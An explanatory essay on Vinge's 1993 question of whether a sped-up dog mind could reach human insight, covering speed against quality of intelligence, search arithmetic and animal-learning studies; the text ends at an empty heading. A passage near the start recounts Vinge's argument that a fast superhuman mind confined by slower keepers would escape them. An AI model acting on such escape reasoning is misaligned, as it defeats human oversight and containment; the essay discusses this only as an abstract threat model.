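# Vinge's sped-up dog: can faster thinking substitute for better thinking?

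## What did Vinge say about the sped-up dog, and why?

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a short paper on machines more intelligent than their makers, Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running on much faster machinery would reach any human insight after a thousand years of its own time. Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, used this thought experiment to distinguish minds that are only faster than ours from minds that are better. He thought the better ones mattered more for picturing the future.

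Vinge wrote the paper for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. The organisers wanted speculative ideas about the far future. They looked for keynote speakers who had each made major contributions in two fields, according to the foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993).

Vinge argued that technology would soon produce entities with greater than human intelligence, and that the change would be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He called this event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It might come from computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised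 if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He drew partly on the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had described an "intelligence explosion". Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a better one, starting a runaway process of improvement.

Vinge admitted that he could describe the world after the Singularity only by analogy, and he kept returning to the gap between people and animals. In a talk twelve years later, Vinge (2005) compared the Singularity with the printing press, agriculture, fire and the beginnings of life, and thought the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom was perhaps the closest match.

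### The prisoner and the dog

Vinge mentioned the dog in a dispute about safety with Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming but held that people could confine them and safely examine and use their results. Vinge thought that confinement could not work. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that you would get free, given years of your own time. You have the same kind of mind as your masters, and Vinge thought that having far more time to use it would be enough for you to escape.

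The prisoner is Vinge's example of weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind that differs from ours only in speed. He used the term strong superhumanity for a mind that exceeds ours in more than speed. He found it hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like, though the difference appeared to him "profound", and he illustrated it with a dog. "Imagine running a dog mind at very high speed," he wrote. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

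Within a few lines, Vinge claims that a prisoner who thinks fast enough could outwit his jailer, and doubts that speeding up a dog's mind would give it a single human thought. These claims are consistent. The prisoner is competing with people whose minds work like his, so he only needs an idea that a person could have, whereas the dog needs one that is beyond dogs. The dog lacks quality of intelligence, meaning which problems a mind can solve, and how well, when it has plenty of time.

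Vinge says only that the dog's speed is "very high", and his thousand refers to years of living. People who retell the question often say instead that the dog runs a thousand times faster. A factor of 1,000 does appear in the next paragraph, but there he is imagining a willing slave with 1,000 times its owner's capabilities. The mistake is important because it emphasizes the dog's speed, which turns out to matter very little to the question.

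### Working the clock

Two terms help here. The speed-up factor is how many times more mental steps a mind takes per second of outside time than it did before. Subjective time is time as counted in the mind's own steps. Multiplication links them:

subjective time = speed-up factor × outside time

The prisoner in the house has a speed-up factor of one million. At that factor, a thousand subjective years (about 8.77 million hours) pass in about 8.8 hours. At a factor of 1,000 they take one calendar year, and with no speed-up they take a thousand. The dog lives the same life in each case, so the question is in effect whether an ordinary dog that never died would arrive at human insight. The high speed only shortens the observers' wait.

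This assumes that the dog's surroundings speed up with it. In the ordinary world, a dog sped up a million times would experience the two seconds it takes someone to put down a bowl as 23 days. Vinge did not specify where the dog would live, but it would presumably need simulated surroundings that run as fast as it does. The roboticist Hans Moravec, another of the keynote speakers, discussed this sort of problem in a workshop paper in the same NASA volume. He imagined hardware so fast that one second of real time gives a subjective year of thought. At that rate, the dog's thousand years would take about 17 minutes. He also held that a human mind moved into a machine would still need at least the illusion of a body, since people in sensory-deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after twelve hours.

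### The qualifications

Short retellings tend to leave out Vinge's hedges. He wrote that a weakly superhuman mind "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". For a mind sped up a million times, three weeks of outside time would be about 57,000 subjective years, more than ten times as long as people have had writing. Vinge did not explain whether the machinery, the mind's sanity or its supply of new thoughts would burn out.

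A remark near the end of the paper suggests that a sped-up mind may run out of new thoughts. Discussing immortality, Vinge claimed that a mind must grow to live indefinitely, because within a few millennia a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. This estimate does not fit well with the estimate of when a sped-up mind would burn out. At the prisoner's speed, three thousand years pass in little more than a day outside, so a mind that went stale on that schedule would repeat itself for weeks before it burned out. Vinge gave no calculation for either figure, and both look like guesses. Still, they express the view that extra time helps a mind that cannot grow only until it has used up what it had.

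Vinge's other hedge comes in brackets directly after the question, where he added that if the dog mind "were cleverly rewired" and only then run at high speed, "we might see something different". This implies that the obstacle is how the dog's mind is organised, and that speed would be useful if the organisation changed. The concession is larger than its place in brackets suggests, because a sped-up person with tens of thousands of years to study their own brain might find a way to do some rewiring, and would then have more than speed alone.

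In a revised text from the same year, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, kept the dog question word for word but cut the concession about rewiring. He also softened the complaint that follows it, changing "most" to "many" in his claim that most speculations about superintelligence seem to rest on the weakly superhuman model. An anthology later reprinted the essay with notes he had added in 2003. In those notes, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, commented on many passages but not on the dog. Both later texts therefore make the claim about the dog more flatly than the first version did.

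### How cleanly Vinge separated speed from quality

Vinge did not define strong superhumanity, but he suggested features it might have, none of which a faster clock would supply. He expected such beings to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing allow. He imagined them copying and merging pieces of themselves, with a self-awareness that could grow or shrink to fit the problem. One of them would probably be a "Society of Mind", AI researcher Marvin Minsky's phrase for a mind made up of many lesser parts, though in this case some of the parts would be very competent.

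Vinge also considered the reverse case, a human-equivalent mind that runs slowly. He suggested that someone might build one on hardware weaker than a brain by giving up speed, producing an artificial being that was "literally slow". He called the possibility far-fetched, but it assumes that a mind can think as well as a person without thinking as fast.

Elsewhere in the paper, Vinge distinguishes less clearly between faster and better thinking. To explain why progress would accelerate, he wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, whereas people run what-ifs in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds, he argued, would bring a change as radical as the one that separates people from the lower animals. In that passage the gap between people and animals looks like a gap in speed,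 which conflicts with the point of his dog question. The two are partly compatible, because people became faster at solving problems by acquiring a new ability, the inner simulation, and speeding up an animal that lacked it would not have had the same result. The step from human simulation to faster simulation is harder to reconcile with the dog question, since Vinge names no new ability there and seems to derive a radical change from speed alone.

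By 2003 Vinge had a further reason to doubt that better hardware brings better thinking. He wrote in his notes that the strongest argument against the Singularity is that people may build machines with enough raw power but never learn to organise the parts into anything superhuman. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, which includes speed, bandwidth and memory. Every tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to that maximum, so going from 1,000 times today's hardware to 1,000,000 times would add no more than going from 1 to 1,000. Vinge was writing about software engineering rather than the dog, and he gave no data for the law.

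Vinge gave his plainest account of what speed would and would not do in September 1998, when he answered critics in an email discussion of the Singularity. They had raised the case of uploads, also called emulations, which are copies of brains detailed enough to run as computer programs. Vinge saw a special virtue in the idea because it avoids most people's reasons for thinking machine minds impossible. But he said its most conservative form, in which the copies merely run faster, would give only weak superhumanity. The uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", and even immortality would take them no further than the original blueprint allowed. He added that, to the outside world, a form of superhumanity would still exist.

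A keeper who came back after 8.8 hours to find a thousand years of a competent person's work might have trouble telling it from the work of a genius. The keeper could tell whether the mind was strong or weak in Vinge's sense only by giving it problems that a thousand years of competent work could not solve.

### The argument in steps

Vinge never laid his argument out in order, and he left the middle of it for the reader to supply. Written out, it runs:

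1. Speed does not lift a dog to human insight, even over a thousand subjective years.
2. A sped-up human is limited in the same way: some insights lie beyond a human-equivalent mind, and more time would not bring it to them.
3. Guesses about the world after the Singularity should therefore rest on strong superhumanity, and not on minds like ours with a faster clock.

Step 1 is the easiest to test against evidence. It depends on what changes and what stays the same when a mind runs faster, and on whether a dog could learn what people know in a thousand years. Computation theory also raises a difficult case, in which dogs might carry out a genius's thinking by following simple steps that no dog understands.

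Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument, because Vinge supported it only with the parallel to the dog. People may have crossed some threshold of general reasoning that dogs have not, and if so, a sped-up human might get much further than a sped-up dog. The closest thing to a direct test is to see whether people or AI models can make up for lower ability with more time.

Step 3 could fail even if the other two steps hold. Vinge's prisoner gets free by speed alone, so before setting weak superhumanity aside, a forecaster has to ask how much advantage a faster but no smarter mind would have over slower rivals. The computer scientist Toby Walsh has since used the dog to argue against the intelligence explosion, though Vinge himself expected one.

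## What does running a mind faster change, and what does it leave the same?

A simple model of a mind shows what a faster clock can change. At each moment the mind is in some state, meaning everything inside it that affects what it does next, such as which nerve cells are firing, how strongly they connect and what it remembers. Its senses also bring in some input. A rule f turns the two into the next state:

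next state = f(present state, input)

Running the mind k times faster multiplies the number of these steps per second by k and does not change f. Learning does not require a change to f either. When a dog learns where its owner keeps the food, its state changes, and f already describes how that happens. The clever rewiring that Vinge allowed for in parentheses would replace f with a different rule. If the mind behaves partly at random, f gives the probability of each possible next state, and running the mind faster does not change those probabilities.

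### The same thoughts, sooner

If a mind has no input and no randomness, its starting state determines every later state, so running it a thousand times faster produces the same series of thoughts in a thousandth of the time. Speeding it up can't add a human-level insight to its first trillion steps if they didn't contain one at ordinary speed.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagined a virtual society running on ever faster computers. He argued that since the members' surroundings would speed up along with them, they would notice the change only if they could see the real world, which would seem to slow down.

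People outside would certainly notice if a mind ran faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers a similar case, in which AI systems speed up AI research. If progress with human researchers alone would follow a curve A(t), a pure tenfold speed-up turns it into A(10t). The curve keeps its shape, but each year now brings a decade of progress, which is enough to bring on many of the dangers. The shape is what matters for the dog, because if its understanding levels off after ten years, speeding it up makes it level off sooner, at the same height.

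### A fast mind in a slow world

A mind sped up by a factor of k that deals with the ordinary world gets only 1/k as much input per subjective second as it did before. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, someone talking at 150 words a minute would produce about one word every seven subjective minutes. A dog sped up that much still has a dog's rule, but the different input leads it through different states, and its history soon has little in common with an ordinary dog's.

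According to Hutter, a faster agent is "deprived of information" from its own point of view, but it has more capacity to think about what it does observe. Its decisions are better reasoned but less informed per unit of its own time, and more intelligent per unit of the world's time. Whether the faster mind looks cleverer therefore depends partly on which clock the observer uses, and Hutter concluded that it is hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence. He still held that humans are "not faster but more intelligent than dogs", though he admitted that nobody can pinpoint why.

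He also added that extra computing improves decisions only if the decision procedure makes good use of it. A chess player with an hour to spare can work through more lines of play. A sped-up dog that experiences hours between one event and the next might reflect on what it has seen or might sleep, depending on f.

### Three gifts

Retellings of the dog story tend to conflate quicker reactions, a longer lifetime of experience, and more memory. Speed alone does not provide all three, and what it does provide depends on the dog's environment.

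| Where the sped-up dog lives | Quicker reactions | A thousand years of experience | More memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary world | Yes | No: at a factor of 1,000 it gets one year of events | No |
| Surroundings that run as fast as it does | No, because everything around it is just as quick | Yes | No |

Vinge asked about years of "living", which suggests that things happen to the dog, so he therefore grants it about eighty ordinary dog lifetimes of experience. Faster reactions help a mind that has slower opponents, as his prisoner does, but the dog has none.

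In Vinge's question, the dog thinks faster but has no more memory than before. This matters because he asked whether the years would *add up* to something. A brain of fixed size has to fit eighty lifetimes into the space that normally holds one. If it runs out of room, new memories will displace old ones, and the dog may know no more in year 900 than it did in year 50. Nobody knows how much spare room a dog's brain has, so this is only a possible obstacle.

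Letting the animal keep notes could add the ability it lacks. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern considered an ant with "galaxies of notebooks" and billions of years to fill them. In theory, even a very simple device can carry out any computation if it has enough notes, enough time and the right instructions, but time and paper do not supply the instructions. Gwern allowed that such an ant could perhaps understand human civilisation, but thought the understanding would end up in the notebooks rather than in the ant. He also asked how the ant would have learned to use notebooks well in the first place.

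### Does a fixed mind have to repeat itself?

Vinge remarked that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a tape loop within a few thousand years. A similar result can be proved for a closed system with no input, no randomness and N possible states. After N steps, the system has occupied N + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so it must have been in at least one state twice. Each state always leads to the same next state, so the system then repeats the same cycle forever.

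For a brain, N is far too large for this to matter. A mind that takes 1,000 steps per subjective second would take about 3.2 × 10^13 steps in a thousand subjective years. A device with just 45 on-off switches has 2^45 possible states, about 3.5 × 10^13, so it could in principle run for that long without repeating. Gwern puts a cat's brain at about 760 million nerve cells. Even if each cell could only be on or off, the number of possible states would have over 200 million digits. Speed makes no difference either, because the theorem is stated in steps, not seconds.

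The theorem sets the latest point at which a mind's states can begin to repeat, but they may begin to repeat much earlier. For example, under a rule that sends every state to deep sleep, repetition begins almost at once, however many states the brain could have had.

Vinge presumably did not mean exact repetition, since even someone who tells the same story every Christmas is never in quite the same brain state twice. A long life would resemble a tape loop if the mind ran out of thoughts that differ in some way that matters, and there are far fewer of those than there are brain states. If a dog had a million such thoughts, one a minute would use them up in under two years. If it had a trillion, a thousand years at that rate would use less than a tenth of a percent of them. No one knows how to count such thoughts, so Vinge's remark is a guess about psychology. His figure also changed. Five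 years later he could imagine living a thousand years or even ten thousand, but he thought he would have to become something greater to live a million or a billion.

The surroundings matter as well, because input can break a mind's repetitive patterns. A dog that spends a thousand years in one simulated yard might stagnate when a dog in a richer world would not. In that case, the failure would reflect the limits of the yard as much as those of the dog.

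### Small chances and no chance

There are cases in which time clearly does buy success. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and three million have about a 95% chance. If the chance per attempt is zero, it stays zero however many attempts are made. People who disagree about the dog can be read as disagreeing about whether its chance per attempt is small or zero.

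The longer the dog lives, the smaller p, its chance of success per attempt, can be while eventual success remains likely. A dog that made one attempt every minute, day and night, would make about 526 million in a thousand years. If p is one in a million, success is practically certain. If p is one in a trillion, the chance of any success in that time is about one in 1,900. An observer who watched the dog fail couldn't tell whether p was one in a trillion or zero. Answering no to Vinge's question is therefore a weaker claim than saying that dogs could never do it.

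Treating the attempts as independent is generous, since they all come from the same mind following the same rule. Suppose you think there is one chance in ten that a dog's mind can form the insight at all, and that if it can, each attempt works one time in a million. A billion attempts would bring the overall chance up to one in ten, but further attempts would not raise it, because the other nine chances in ten are that the dog's mind can't form the insight however long it tries. Learning could raise the chance of success from one attempt to the next, if dogs can learn the right sort of thing.

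Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, made a recent version of the zero-chance claim in a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said that a pigeon asked to think hard about chess would not get far, even if it thought for a thousand years. His point was that a mind needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps. The pigeon was an illustration, and Brown offered no animal experiments to support it.

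In another of his examples, someone who does not know a person's date of birth, and cannot look it up, will not find it by thinking longer. This case is different because the chance per guess is not zero. A century has about 36,500 dates, and at one guess a minute you could go through all of them in under four weeks. The right date would be among your guesses, but you could not tell which it was. An attempt should therefore count as a success in the formula only if someone can recognise it as one. A person trying to open a combination lock can do this because the lock opens. A dog that stumbled on a human insight would have to notice that it was worth keeping, which may be as far beyond the dog's ability as the insight itself.

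### What extra speed buys in a search

Blind repetition is a crude way to use time. A mind can also search systematically, trying every option at each step and then every option that follows. With b options at each step, looking d steps ahead means examining about b^d possibilities. A speed-up factor of k lets the searcher examine k times as many in the same outside time, which adds

log k ÷ log b

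levels to the search. A thousandfold speed-up therefore buys about 10 more levels when each step has two options, because 2^10 is 1,024, and only 3 when each step has ten. A millionfold speed-up buys 20 and 6. Each further multiplication of speed adds the same few levels, the pattern in Vinge's half-joking law about software.

Better judgement can deepen a search far more than extra speed can. A searcher that examines a trillion possibilities gets 12 levels deep when each step has ten options. If it could tell at a glance which two of the ten were worth examining, the same trillion would take it about 40 levels deep. Without that judgement, it would have to run about 10^28 times faster to reach the same depth. The judgement has to be reliable, because a searcher that discards the best option early will never return to it.

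How much speed helps also depends on the problem. Hutter compared noughts and crosses with chess. Perfect play in noughts and crosses is easy to learn, and running faster cannot improve a player that has learned it. Given enough speed, a simple chess program could in principle play perfectly by searching to the end of the game, with no change to its rule, but that search needs more computing than anyone could carry out. For more realistic problems, especially ones that involve learning, Hutter noted that many AI methods level off short of the best answer even with unlimited computing.

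Some writers have built a general argument on these diminishing returns, using computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Naam observed that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, and that the field is still hard. Even with the fastest approximate methods, the work grows with the square of the problem's size, so a thousandfold speed-up handles a problem only about 32 times larger. Naam applied the same square law to the design of minds. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent, the next gain would be 19%, and all the gains together would at most double the first AI's intelligence.

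The arithmetic is right if the square law holds, but Naam took that law from chemistry by analogy. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, published a similar argument based on chess. Its author found it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns of this kind, but said nobody can know for sure. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, a friendly rebuttal of Naam, compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which depends on a chain of probabilities that no one knows well enough.

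Gwern's reply, the most detailed, breaks the complexity argument into steps and disputes the premises one by one. Many of the discouraging results concern exact answers to the worst cases, which people rarely need. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem, yet researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors by design. Difficulty can grow just as steeply for two minds while one of them handles problems ten times the size, because it has better hardware or more of it.

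His main point was that solving slightly larger problems can bring much larger rewards. A horse can win a race, and the prize, by a fraction of a second. Gwern calculated from chess ratings that the program Komodo, as of 2016, would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Ignoring draws, Komodo would have about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Small advantages can also compound over a lifetime of decisions.

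This reply refutes the claim that diminishing returns make extra speed worthless, and it applies well to Vinge's prisoner, who needs only to stay ahead of his masters. It applies much less well to the dog. Komodo's advantage grows over a match because it can already win a single game, but a dog that cannot play chess has no chance of winning however many games it plays.

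## Would a thousand years be enough for a dog to learn what people know?

Nobody has tested whether the dog would fail. Walsh (2016) used the dog to argue against an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. In his reply, *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) granted that the argument makes intuitive sense, since no one has ever trained a dog to play chess. But he thought it "entirely possible" that a dog with thousands of years of training would learn to play a decent game. He wrote that the argument is only speculation until someone can run the experiment on an accurate digital dog.

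Vinge asked about a thousand years of living, but Yampolskiy gave his dog the advantage of thousands of years of lessons from teachers who already know the answers. Those teachers, like the rest of the dog's surroundings, would have to be sped up as much as the dog. A dog that learned chess this way would know something that people know, but it would not have worked it out alone. Most of the evidence from animal studies is about what teaching can do.

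### Yampolskiy's case for the dog

Yampolskiy pointed out that trainers have taught animals to understand and even use human sign language, and to do some basic arithmetic. Educators have also found ways to teach very complex behaviour to people with learning disabilities whom others had written off. These cases are a good reason to distrust confident guesses about what a learner can't do. They are weaker evidence that a dog could learn chess, because the people have human brains and the animals' achievements fall well short of chess.

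He also argued that a dog's neural network is very similar to a human's. He anticipated the objection that language depends on brain structures that dogs largely lack, so a dog would need millions of years of evolution rather than thousands of years of training. He answered that brain structures are more general than they look. Stroke patients can recover lost abilities because the brain reorganises itself, and some people who lack most of their brain tissue have nearly normal abilities.

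For that last claim he cited a 2007 case report in *The Lancet* about a white-collar worker in France whose skull was largely filled with fluid. The man had a job and a family, but his IQ was 75, so "near normal" overstates his abilities. His brain also developed from human genes, among people who talked to him. His case suggests that a brain with human organisation can do a lot with little tissue. If so, organisation matters more than the amount of tissue, and speeding up a brain does not improve its organisation.

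Yampolskiy's remaining example is the Intel 286, a 1980s computer processor that could recognise live speech if it ran faster. It fails only because the words arrive faster than it can process them. Given a recording and enough memory, it could produce the same transcript at its ordinary speed, hours or days late, because it can run any program that fits in its memory and programmers can write one for speech. The dispute is over whether a dog's brain is general in this way. The only known way to get a dog to play chess is to train it, and nobody knows whether that would work. Vinge's dog also has no deadline, so it does not have the problem that extra speed would solve for the 286.

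### Three years with one border collie

*Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents* (Pilley and Reid, 2010) describes how trainers taught a border collie called Chaser the names of 1,022 toys, balls and other objects. They trained her for four to five hours a day over three years, introducing one or two names a day and repeating each name 20 to 40 times in a session. They counted a name as learned when she picked the right object out of eight, eight times in a row, which would happen by luck about once in 17 million attempts. Chaser met this standard for every name.

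She also remembered the old names as she learned new ones. Every month, her trainers tested her on everything she had learned, in sets of 20 objects. She got at least 18 right in each of 838 sets with a trainer present. She did as well in 145 other sets, when the trainer was in another room and could not give her hints. Several months after those tests ended, she correctly fetched 46 of 50 objects in an auditorium with about 100 noisy students.

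Pilley and Reid saw no slowing in her learning. They set the pace themselves and ended the training when they could no longer spare the hours, so they could not tell how fast she might have learned or where she would have stopped. At the same rate, a dog would learn about 341,000 names in a thousand years. That is a vast vocabulary, but the pace is slow by human standards, since children learn tens of thousands of words in just a few years, according to *Fast mapping in hominids*.

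The projection is hard to believe, because a dog needs practice to remember old names. Suppose the dog must fetch each object once a month, and each fetch takes 30 seconds. Practice would then fill a training day of four and a half hours once the dog knew about 16,000 names, after 48 years. If one fetch a year were enough, practice would fill the day at about 194,000 names, after roughly 570 years. Nobody knows how much practice such a large vocabulary would need.

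Memorising 341,000 items would not be enough to make a dog a chess player. Suppose the dog plays Black and memorises one good reply to every position it might face. If White has 20 possible first moves and about 30 at each later turn, covering Black's first three moves would take 18,620 replies, or about 55 years at Chaser's rate. The fourth move would add 540,000 replies and nearly 1,600 years. Human players don't need such a list because they can apply what they know to positions they have never seen. A dog would have to do the same, so how well its learning carries over to new cases matters more than how much it can store.

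Chaser may also be a poor guide to dogs in general. Researchers now call dogs like her gifted word learners, and most dogs lack their ability, according to *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs*. Scientific American's *Some Dogs Can Learn Categories like Human Toddlers Do* describes Arya, a border collie in Italy who can learn a toy's name from one or two mentions. *Dogs with a large vocabulary of object labels learn new labels* (Dror, Miklósi and colleagues, 2026) found that a small group of gifted dogs could learn toy names by overhearing people talk to each other, as children can at 18 months.

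Pilley credited Chaser's training, telling Scientific American that "Chaser is not special". Later research suggests otherwise. Vetmeduni, a veterinary university in Vienna, said the gifted dogs' ability probably came from a combination of individual predisposition and life experience. If predisposition matters that much, the outcome of Vinge's experiment could depend on which dog was chosen.

### Does the learning carry over?

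Some of Chaser's learning carried over to new cases. Pilley and Reid combined three commands she knew (take, paw and nose) with three toys they had never paired with those commands, and she did the right thing to the right toy on all 14 trials. She also learned to fetch "a toy" from a mixture of her own toys and similar household objects that were off limits, so she could not have relied on general appearance alone. In the research that Scientific American reported, gifted dogs also extended the labels "pull" and "throw" to new toys according to how people used them.

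Chaser could also infer which object a new name referred to. When she heard an unfamiliar name and saw one unfamiliar object among seven familiar ones, she fetched the unfamiliar one in all eight tests. But she soon forgot the names she had worked out. She got all eight right immediately afterwards, five after ten minutes and only one the next day. She needed more play and repetition to remember a name for longer. A dog without a trainer might therefore make thousands of these inferences and remember few of the names.

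Dogs have done worse on tasks that require understanding how objects connect. In *Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) fail to show understanding of means-end connections*, Osthaus, Lea and Slater (2004) placed a treat inside a transparent box and tied it to a string that the dogs could reach. All 16 dogs in the first experiment learned to get the treat, and their times stopped improving after about five trials. When the experimenters laid the string at an angle, 13 of the 16 dogs pawed at least once at the spot nearest the food, where there was no string to pull.

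In the hardest version, two strings crossed and only one held food. None of the 12 dogs chose correctly on more than 10 of 20 trials, and their average of 7.5 was worse than guessing. They kept pulling the string whose end was nearest the food, and they did not improve with practice. Mistakes had little consequence, however, because the dogs could still get the treat by pulling the other string. A thousand years of practice with such weak correction might only strengthen the habit.

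Broad training does not necessarily help either. In the experiments reported in *Dogs, Canis familiaris, fail to copy intransitive actions*, dogs did not copy the actions they were shown, even though their owners had already taught them most of these actions under other commands. Dogs with extensive training in many kinds of tasks did no better.

### Twenty trials or fifty thousand

Twenty trials is very little practice, as Osthaus and colleagues said. Early failure can mislead, as an experiment with baboons shows. In *Orthographic Processing in Baboons (Papio papio)*, Grainger, Dufau and colleagues (2012) gave six baboons free access to touch screens that showed four-letter strings. The baboons earned food by telling English words from nonsense such as "DRAN" and "TELK". Over the first 2,000 trials, each baboon mostly gave one answer whatever was on the screen. After a month and a half,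 they were about 75% accurate and had each learned between 81 and 308 words. By then each had done between 43,041 and 61,142 trials, according to *Deep Learning of Orthographic Representations in Baboons*.

The baboons had learned more than a list of words, though they were not reading, since the words meant nothing to them. All six were less likely to reject a new word than a new nonsense string, which suggests that they had learned which letter combinations are typical of words. This ability was weak. Linke, Bröker and colleagues (2017), in *Are baboons learning "orthographic" representations?*, looked at two of the baboons in detail. In the last 10,000 trials, one classified new words correctly 50% of the time, and the other, which had learned the most words, 55%.

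Linke and colleagues also questioned whether the baboons needed to know anything about letters. They built a computer model that detects edges in an image and adjusts the link between each edge and the answer according to how wrong its last prediction was. When they also fed the model each baboon's choices, it followed the rises and falls in that animal's accuracy. *A Visual-Familiarity Account of Evidence for Orthographic Processing in Baboons (Papio papio)* offers a similar explanation, based on how familiar the strings looked. Training may also draw on existing abilities. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* identifies a possible basis for the skill in a visual area of untrained monkeys' brains.

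The same simple model would be expected to reach perfect accuracy after very little training if it didn't have to copy the baboons' choices. The baboons were still making mistakes after tens of thousands of trials. Linke and colleagues suggested that attention, motivation and earlier training might explain the difference. If they are right, the baboons were limited by something other than time, and another thousand years at the screen might not have helped them much.

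The best evidence for Yampolskiy comes from pigeons. In *Columban Simulation Project 2.0*, Scarf and Colombo (2020) reported that four pigeons learned the baboons' task and scored 63% on new words, against the baboons' 62.1%. The pigeons took up to two years or more, about 16 times as long as the baboons, and learned only 26 to 58 words. In another task, pigeons learned to put pictures of one, two and three items in order, then applied the rule to pairs showing five to nine items, scoring 73.6% against 74% for monkeys. The pigeons needed well over a year of training, while the monkeys needed months.

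In these cases, a slower learner did as well as a faster one on new examples after training for longer. Scarf and Colombo concluded that pigeons and primates differ in how fast they learn these tasks but not in how they solve them. We would expect this if time could make up for a less capable brain. However, the result covers only tasks that both kinds of animal can learn, and sorting letter strings is much simpler than playing chess.

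Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues found a similar result in 2020 with nested sequences, in which one pair of items sits inside another. Nesting is important in human language, where one clause can sit inside another. Young children and adults extended the nesting to new items spontaneously, while monkeys did so only after extra exposure. *Dogs as a model to study the emergence of concept manipulation skills* only proposes such tests for dogs.

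Successful training also depends on the trainer. Scarf and Colombo describe an earlier experiment in which researchers taught pigeons to push a box towards a target and, separately, to climb on a box to reach a toy banana. When the researchers hung the banana away from the box, a pigeon pushed the box underneath it, climbed up and pecked the banana. The pigeon combined the two skills, but the researchers had known which two it would need. A dog living alone for a thousand years would have to discover the useful skills as well as combine them.

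### What nerve cells can tell us

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about half a billion nerve cells in a dog's cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, and about 16 billion in a human's. If the cells in both fired at similar rates, a dog's cortex running about 30 times faster would produce roughly as many nerve-cell firings per second as a human's, but that would not necessarily let the dog learn what people know.

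But the connections between nerve cells also store what a brain has learned, and running a brain faster adds no storage. A computer with one processor can do the work of 30 by taking the parts in turn, but only if it has somewhere to store the intermediate results. The cell counts therefore give some reason to expect a dog to run out of storage sooner than a person, though we can't work out from them how soon, or which ideas would no longer fit.

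Cell counts also leave out how the cells connect, which may matter more. Pigeons have much smaller brains than baboons but did as well as baboons at recognizing new words. A dog's smaller cortex makes it plausible that a dog could never have some thoughts, but we can't work out which ones from a cell count.

### A thousand years alone

What a dog could work out by itself is hard to compare fairly with what people know, because people get most of their knowledge from other people. Humans with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years without writing or science. Someone who watched them for any thousand of those years would have seen no algebra, but would have been wrong to conclude that human brains could not do it.

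The fair comparison for a dog living alone is a person who somehow survives childhood alone, without language or teachers, and then lives for a thousand years. This person would have one big advantage over early human societies, because they would not die after a few decades and leave someone else to start again. But they would have nobody to correct their mistakes, share the work or pass on a good idea. They might make tools and learn a great deal about local plants and animals, but they probably would not invent calculus.

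People who grew up alone might not develop a full language. When schools in Nicaragua brought deaf children together from the late 1970s, the children created a new sign language within a few decades. Deaf children who grow up without other signers usually develop much simpler systems of gestures. Human brains seem well prepared for language, but people need others to build a full one with.

The answer therefore depends heavily on what counts as a "human insight." Human infants begin to understand how a means leads to an end at around eight months, according to Osthaus and colleagues, so learning which crossed string holds the food might qualify. A dog could plausibly learn that in a thousand years. If the standard is algebra, an isolated human might fail too, and the dog's failure would be weak evidence about how dogs and people differ.

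Culture does not explain the whole difference, though, because a pet dog, unlike a lone human, has a culture to learn from and still absorbs very little of it. Pet dogs grow up in human families and hear people talk every day, in what *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs* calls a "relatively similar linguistic environment" to that of infants. Children learn to speak a language in that environment, while even gifted dogs learn mainly names and commands.

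This could still be a matter of time. A child needs about three years to speak in sentences. A dog that learned a hundred times more slowly would need 300 years, so no dog has lived long enough to show that it could. The pigeons' slow success makes this possibility harder to dismiss, although no one has found a dog that made gradual progress towards grammar until old age stopped it.

Living with people may also make dogs worse at some problems. Osthaus and colleagues suggested that dogs might have lost the ability to solve tasks like string-pulling because humans always do such things for them. They pointed to a study in which two parrots with language training asked their trainers for the treat, while parrots without it worked out how to use the string. A dog alone for a thousand years would have more reason to solve its own problems, but it would lose the human help that much of its apparent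 cleverness depends on.

### What an experiment would have to settle

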